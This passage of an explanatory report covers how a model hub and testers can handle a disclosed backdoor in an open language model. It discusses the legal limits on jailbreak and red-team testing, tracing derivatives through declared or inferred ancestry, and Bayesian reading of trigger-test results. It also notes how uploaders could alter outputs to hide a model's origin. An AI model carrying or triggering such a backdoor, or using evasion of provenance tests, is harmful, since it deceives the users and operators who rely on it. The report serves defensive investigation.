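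If an operator threatens a tester with a claim under section 1201, the Copyright Office's reasoning should help the tester, although courts don't have to follow it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* stresses that researchers still have no exemption. Breaking the encryption on a model file for non-security research probably remains illegal, and the decision doesn't affect the CFAA. The Copyright Office also said that it was not approving the practice of opening new accounts.

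A separate exemption already covers good-faith security research, and a backdoor test is more likely to qualify for it than a bias test. The next round of exemptions has begun, and petitions are due by 24 August 2026. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from someone who does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 makes it an offence to impair a computer, intentionally or recklessly, through an unauthorised act, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

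An operator that offers a public endpoint has consented to ordinary prompts. Whether prompts that break its terms are lawful is less clear in the UK than in the United States, because consent under the Act must cover the particular kind of access. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employee with permission to view some customer accounts wasn't authorised to view others on the same system. That case concerned data the employee had no permission to view, whereas a jailbreak may use only a program that the tester is allowed to use. But a tester who had accepted terms that prohibit jailbreaks would struggle to claim they didn't know the operator forbade them.

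Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Testers can't rely on such a defence until it comes into force, and if it is limited to security vulnerabilities, it might not cover every jailbreak.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is an operator's promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) proposes two. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because an operator that has promised not to sue can still stop a test by closing the account.

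In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, published standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report a researcher for good-faith testing, including bypassing technical protections. It also grants a limited waiver of any of its terms that conflict with such testing, and offers to confirm that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues. The definition of good-faith research covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak test would qualify if the tester took care to avoid harm.

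The promise binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes include the company's older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the UK Ministry of Defence among the organisations that trust HackerOne, but it doesn't name any that have adopted the new terms. A tester can check whether a company has adopted them by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page.

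Other companies write their own terms. GitHub treats research within its bug bounty policy as authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA. IBM's policy (2025) covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", a narrower definition than HackerOne's. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability. That rule is better suited to showing that a model has the flaw, which may take only a few prompts, than to showing that it doesn't, for which the tester might want 300.

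### Consent from every operator

A tester who wants to examine all 20 endpoints may need 20 separate agreements. The company that made the base model can't consent on the operators' behalf, because it doesn't control their services. HackerOne described a similar problem in the copyright proceeding, in which AI developers welcome research but the businesses running copies of their systems do not. Some operators also rent computing from a host or resell another company's service, and an operator's safe harbour doesn't bind those third parties.

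The legal work grows with the number of endpoints and could cost far more than the tests. If reading the terms and writing to the operator took half an hour per endpoint, 1,000 endpoints would take 500 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $30,000, compared with about $200 for the queries at 20 cents per endpoint. A tester who skipped this work would breach an unknown number of contracts, possibly under the laws of several countries.

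### What a regulator can demand

A regulator may be able to test a model without the developer's consent. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and require its provider to give access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

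This power might not help much in the example. The Commission can use it to check compliance when the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The law presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The Commission would probably treat that model as general-purpose, since its guideline threshold is 10²³ operations, but not as one with systemic risk.

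The Commission has even less power over the 400 derivatives. Under its 2025 guidelines, a developer who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission could demand access to the company's model in some circumstances, but it couldn't use Article 92 to send the trigger phrase to every endpoint that might run a derivative.

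### What each action risks

Reading the public labels on a hub needs far less permission than running a test, because anyone can open the page. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a US appeals court found that collecting data from public profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. But hiQ later lost on the claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so a tester who collects labels automatically should still follow the hub's terms and rate limits.

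| Action | Permission needed | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Read public labels and configuration files | Usually only the hub's ordinary terms | Low, mainly a contract claim over excessive automated collection |
| Download a model and test it | The licence and any gated terms | Contract or copyright claim, and criminal liability for possessing certain outputs |
| Query an endpoint within its terms | An ordinary account | Low, if the test doesn't damage anything |
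| Query an endpoint against its terms | The operator's consent or a safe harbour | Account ban or contract claim, with a weak CFAA case if the login is valid and more uncertainty in the UK |
| Return after a ban and an order to stay out | The operator's renewed consent | Stronger case under the CFAA or the Computer Misuse Act |
| Trigger a tool action on a live service | Explicit consent from the operator and anyone else whose systems the agent can reach | Highest, with possible civil and criminal liability for damage |

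## When does tracing ancestry work better than testing?

Tracing ancestry works better than testing when the tester doesn't have the trigger phrase, can't run the model, or isn't allowed to query it. It also works better in the first hours after a disclosure, and whenever missing an affected model would do much more harm than sending an unnecessary warning. Testing is better for showing that a particular model has the flaw, and it can find affected models whose uploaders never declared a parent. The two work best together, because interpreting a test result depends on how likely the model was to have the flaw before the test, which its ancestry helps estimate.

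### Reading declared ancestry

The hub's staff can list the 400 declared derivatives in minutes by reading their labels, without downloading any weights. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face's API, an interface for programs, provides each model's tags, number of downloads and upload date.

The search should cover several generations. A developer who fine-tunes one of the 400 derivatives may name only that derivative as the parent, so a search for models that name the company's model would miss the new one. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, wrote a program that follows fine-tuning links in both directions. Starting from 2,975 models used in applications, it found 106,236 more. The hub's staff would only have to follow the links downwards, from the company's model to its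 children and then to theirs.

A deleted model can leave a gap in the ancestry record. In *PeaTMOSS* (2024), a dataset of models and the software that uses them, about 17 per cent of one sample of models became unavailable during the project. If one of the 400 derivatives disappeared, its children's labels would still name it as their parent, but its own label would no longer be there to connect them to the company's model.

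Missing labels are a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues found a declared parent for only 22 per cent of the 16,977 models that a scanning company had flagged as unsafe, although the share may differ for the hub as a whole. Some of the others may have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but the records don't show which ones. Ma and colleagues point out that software libraries are fairly easy to trace, because a program usually comes with a file listing the libraries it needs. To trace models, they had to rely largely on what uploaders wrote.

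Sometimes the uploader mentions the parent in the model's description but leaves the field for it empty. *PeaTMOSS* used a language model to extract this kind of information from the descriptions, which produced 8,829 links between models. The extraction took about 40 hours and cost about $400, or roughly three cents per model.

Labels can also be wrong. According to *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues studied 1.82 million models in *A first look at model supply chain* (2026) and found that 96 per cent had at least one critical field missing or incorrect. That figure counts a model if any critical field is faulty, so the share with a missing or wrong parent could be much lower. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the field for training datasets. Uploaders had entered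 12,514 different names, and the researchers could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub.

An AI bill of materials is meant to improve such records. It's a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets, and details such as its licence. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73 per cent of the bills gave a licence and 39 per cent named a dataset. The score doesn't include the parent model, so a bill could score well without listing the model's ancestry. Filled-in fields may also contain little information, since nearly every bill had a description but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

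### Inferring ancestry from outputs or weights

When there's no label, an investigator can compare the models themselves. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only queries, so it can work on endpoints as well as files. The investigator gives two models the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and records the first token of each answer. The similarity between a candidate g and its suspected parent f is the share of the T prompts on which those tokens match:

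$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=g(x_j)]$$

Any two language models agree some of the time, so the investigator also compares the candidate with controls, which are unrelated models of a similar kind. The investigator infers descent only if the candidate matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any control. With 3,000 prompts and match rates of around 30 per cent, a lead of about two percentage points over the closest control is enough, provided the other controls are further behind.

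Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and the other of models with less than a billion. They first set it the harder task of picking out a model's parent from the whole collection. With 3,000 prompts per model, it identified 89 per cent of the derivatives in the first collection and 82 per cent in the second, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, as they could after a disclosure, nearly every positive result was correct, but the test still missed about as many derivatives.

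Using more prompts finds more derivatives but also raises more false alarms. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of flagged models that were actually derivatives from 95 to 92 per cent. A larger sample can detect smaller similarities, and some of those come from similar training data rather than descent.

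The choice of controls can matter much more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls for the smaller models, fewer than 10 per cent of the positives were correct. That collection included specialised models, and two unrelated coding models can look related if all the controls are general-purpose. In the example, the controls should include the older public model that the company may have started from. If a candidate resembles that model as much as it resembles the company's, the similarity isn't evidence that it inherited the backdoor.

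The investigator can query the company's model and the controls once and reuse the answers for every candidate. Each candidate then has to produce 3,000 single tokens, or about 500 if the investigator chooses prompts on which the known models tend to disagree. The smaller set gave similar accuracy in the study.

Checking a downloaded model's ancestry saves little compared with testing it directly. By the earlier estimate, downloading and loading a model costs about 28 cents, and generating the answers for a trigger test adds about 6 cents. An investigator who has already loaded an unlabelled model to check its ancestry may as well try the trigger too. Checking ancestry has a greater advantage on an endpoint, because the prompts are harmless and the operator never sees the trigger phrase. But if the service samples its answers at random, the investigator has to repeat each prompt to find the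 most likely token.

Comparing weights is simpler when the files are available. It requires no prompts and can run without a GPU. Models trained separately normally start from different random numbers, so their weights have little in common even if their dimensions match. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Horwitz and colleagues that uses weights to reconstruct family trees of models.

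Han and colleagues also describe "LLM DNA", a later method by Wu and colleagues that builds a signature from a model's behaviour and can identify relatives with a different architecture. It might help with distilled models, whose weights may be unrelated to those of the company's model, but Han and colleagues still consider undeclared distillation an open research problem.

An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can make its ancestry harder to trace. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know how the test works, and warn that one who did could alter the outputs to reduce the similarity. Their largest models also had half as many parameters as the company's, so the accuracy figures may not apply exactly to its derivatives.

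### Two errors, and a misleading statistic

Suppose 60 per cent of the 400 derivatives still have the backdoor, though survival in the experiments ranged from almost zero to 100 per cent. Warning the users of all 400 would then raise false alarms for 160 models and miss every affected model among the undeclared derivatives.

Figures from Nguyen and colleagues initially suggest that ancestry is a poor guide. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Searching only the children of flagged models would have missed more than 98 per cent of the 3,765.

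The opposite comparison is more relevant to a warning, because the hub's staff start with a flawed parent and want to know about its children. The flagged models had 419 declared children, of which 43, or about 10 per cent, were flagged too. Less than 1 per cent of all models on the hub were flagged, so the children of flagged models were more than ten times as likely to be flagged as models overall. The 57 and the 43 should match, since both are counts of flagged models with a flagged parent, so the two searches can't have covered exactly the same links. Both counts are also incomplete because some models were never scanned, including most of one family of 24 fine-tuned models.

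Neither percentage applies to backdoors, because most of these flaws are in the model's file, and whether a derivative has one depends largely on how its developer saved it. A developer can remove the danger by loading a parent from a pickle file and saving the derivative in a safer format, or introduce it by starting from a safe parent and saving the derivative as a pickle file containing malicious code. In the family of 24, only four models had switched to the safer format. The others had inherited the parent's format, mostly because nobody changed it.

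A backdoor, by contrast, survives a change of file format, and a model whose parent doesn't have the backdoor is unlikely to acquire it by chance. Ancestry should therefore predict backdoors better than it predicts file flaws, but we can't tell how much better from Nguyen and colleagues' data.

### Combining ancestry with a test result

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the flaw after a test. Let b be the probability before the test, m the test's miss rate and a its false-alarm rate. Then

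$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{bm}{bm+(1-b)(1-a)}$$

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)a}$$

The table uses an assumed miss rate of 5 per cent and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The probabilities before the test are also assumptions, based on what an investigator might know about each model's ancestry.

| Model | Before the test | After a negative | After a positive |
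|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantised copy of the company's model | 90% | 31% | 99.9% |
| Declared fine-tuned derivative | 60% | 7% | 99% |
| Distilled model | 10% | 0.6% | 91% |
| Upload with no known connection | 0.1% | 0.005% | 9% |

A declared derivative that passes the test is almost as likely to have the flaw as an apparently unrelated upload that fails it. Staff who looked only at the test results would clear the first and issue a warning about the second. Retesting the unrelated upload with new prompts would help, because a second failure would raise the probability that it has the flaw from 9 to about 90 per cent, if the errors in the two tests are independent.

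The 31 per cent figure for a quantised copy is probably too high. A backdoor is usually stronger in a quantised copy than in a fine-tuned model, so a test should miss it less often. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

Whether 7 per cent is low enough to withdraw a warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that failing to warn about an affected model does 20 times as much harm as warning about a clean one. A warning is then worthwhile if the flaw's probability is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8 per cent. At 7 per cent, the fine-tuned derivative would keep its warning even though it passed the test. If the harm were five times as great, the threshold would be about 17 per cent and the staff could withdraw the warning.

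To get the derivative below 4.8 per cent, the staff would need a test with a miss rate of about 3 per cent or less. Using more prompts might achieve that if the backdoor is merely weak. If the test might be using the wrong template or trigger position, more prompts won't fix that, and ancestry remains the better reason to keep the warning.

### When a trigger is evidence of descent

A trigger test can also help establish ancestry. Some developers plant a backdoor in their own model so they can later recognise copies of it. Nikolić and colleagues cite several such methods, including one that Adi and colleagues proposed in *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength* (2018). A backdoor planted by an attacker can also help identify copies, even if the attacker didn't intend it to.

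How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often descendants respond than unrelated models do. Suppose that one in 1,000 unlabelled uploads descends from the company's model, that the trigger works in half of the descendants, and that one in 100,000 unrelated models would give an equally clear response. If the trigger works in one of these uploads, the probability that it is a descendant is

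$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.00001}\approx0.98$$

This requires a clear result, such as a response to 30 of 100 prompts containing the phrase and to none without it. If the test accepted weaker evidence and 1 per cent of unrelated models tested positive, the probability would be only about 5 per cent.

A common jailbreak is much weaker evidence of descent. If we again assume rates, say that it works on 80 per cent of descendants and 60 per cent of unrelated models, a success would raise the probability of descent from 0.1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. When a jailbreak works this widely, the hub's staff would do better to test the most popular models, whatever their ancestry.

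A trigger that doesn't work is weak evidence against descent, since fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor. Nikolić and colleagues note that ownership marks have the same weakness. A working trigger is better evidence of descent if the model was uploaded before the disclosure, because once the phrase is public, anyone can train it into an unrelated model, perhaps to discredit a competitor.

### How the routes compare

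The costs in the table are the earlier estimates for a downloaded 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Declared ancestry | Inferred ancestry | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Derivatives with no label or a wrong one | 10 to 20 per cent of derivatives in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, and probably more if the uploader hides the origin | Weak backdoors, and any backdoor that doesn't appear under the test's conditions |
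| False alarms | Descendants that have lost the flaw | The same, plus unrelated models that look similar | Rare for a secret phrase with a fixed output, more common for jailbreaks |
| Cost | Almost nothing | About 28 cents per model, mostly for downloading and loading | About 34 cents per model, plus labour |
| Speed | Minutes | About a day for 400 models on one GPU | About a day for 400 models on one GPU |
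| Legal access | The hub's ordinary terms | The model's licence, or an endpoint's terms for harmless queries | The model's licence, or often the operator's consent for an endpoint |
| Trigger phrase | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

### A working order for the 400 derivatives

The hub's staff could warn the users of all 400 declared derivatives on the first day, along with users of any declared descendants of those models. The warning should state that the model descends from a flawed one and that nobody has tested it yet. The staff can skip a derivative if its weights are older than the first affected revision of the company's model, because it can't have inherited the backdoor from that model. They should check the date of the weights rather than the date of the page, because an uploader may have replaced the weights since creating the page.

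The staff can then test the 400, starting with widely used quantised copies and adapters. If 240 of the models have the backdoor, a test with the error rates assumed above would catch about 228 and wrongly flag about 2. The remaining 170 would pass, including about 12 that have the backdoor. The staff could strengthen the warning for the models that failed and change it to "not detected under these conditions" for those that passed. They should test the most popular of the 170 for longer before withdrawing the warning. Models that won't run properly should keep the original warning.

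The next step is to look for undeclared relatives among uploads with the same dimensions as the company's model. Suppose there are 1,000 such uploads, of which 100 are descendants and 60 have the backdoor. Running the trigger test on all 1,000 would cost about $340 in computing. With the same error rates, it would catch about 57 of the 60 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 9 clean ones.

Comparing each model's weights or outputs with those of the company's model would help the staff interpret these results. Nearly all the false alarms would be among the 900 unrelated models, so a positive result from a model that doesn't resemble the company's needs a second test. The staff should be as cautious about a model that resembles the company's but passes as they are about a declared derivative that passes. Each newly identified descendant may also have derivatives of its own, which the staff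 can look up in the hub's records.

The staff have no authority over the 20 endpoints, but a tester or customer can use harmless prompts to check which of them resemble the company's model, if the operator's terms allow it. The tester can then focus on persuading those operators to run the test themselves or consent to one. If an operator refuses, its customers can judge the risk only from the model's ancestry. If they put the chance of a backdoor near 60 per cent, they would have good reason to stop sending the service confidential data until the operator provides a test result.
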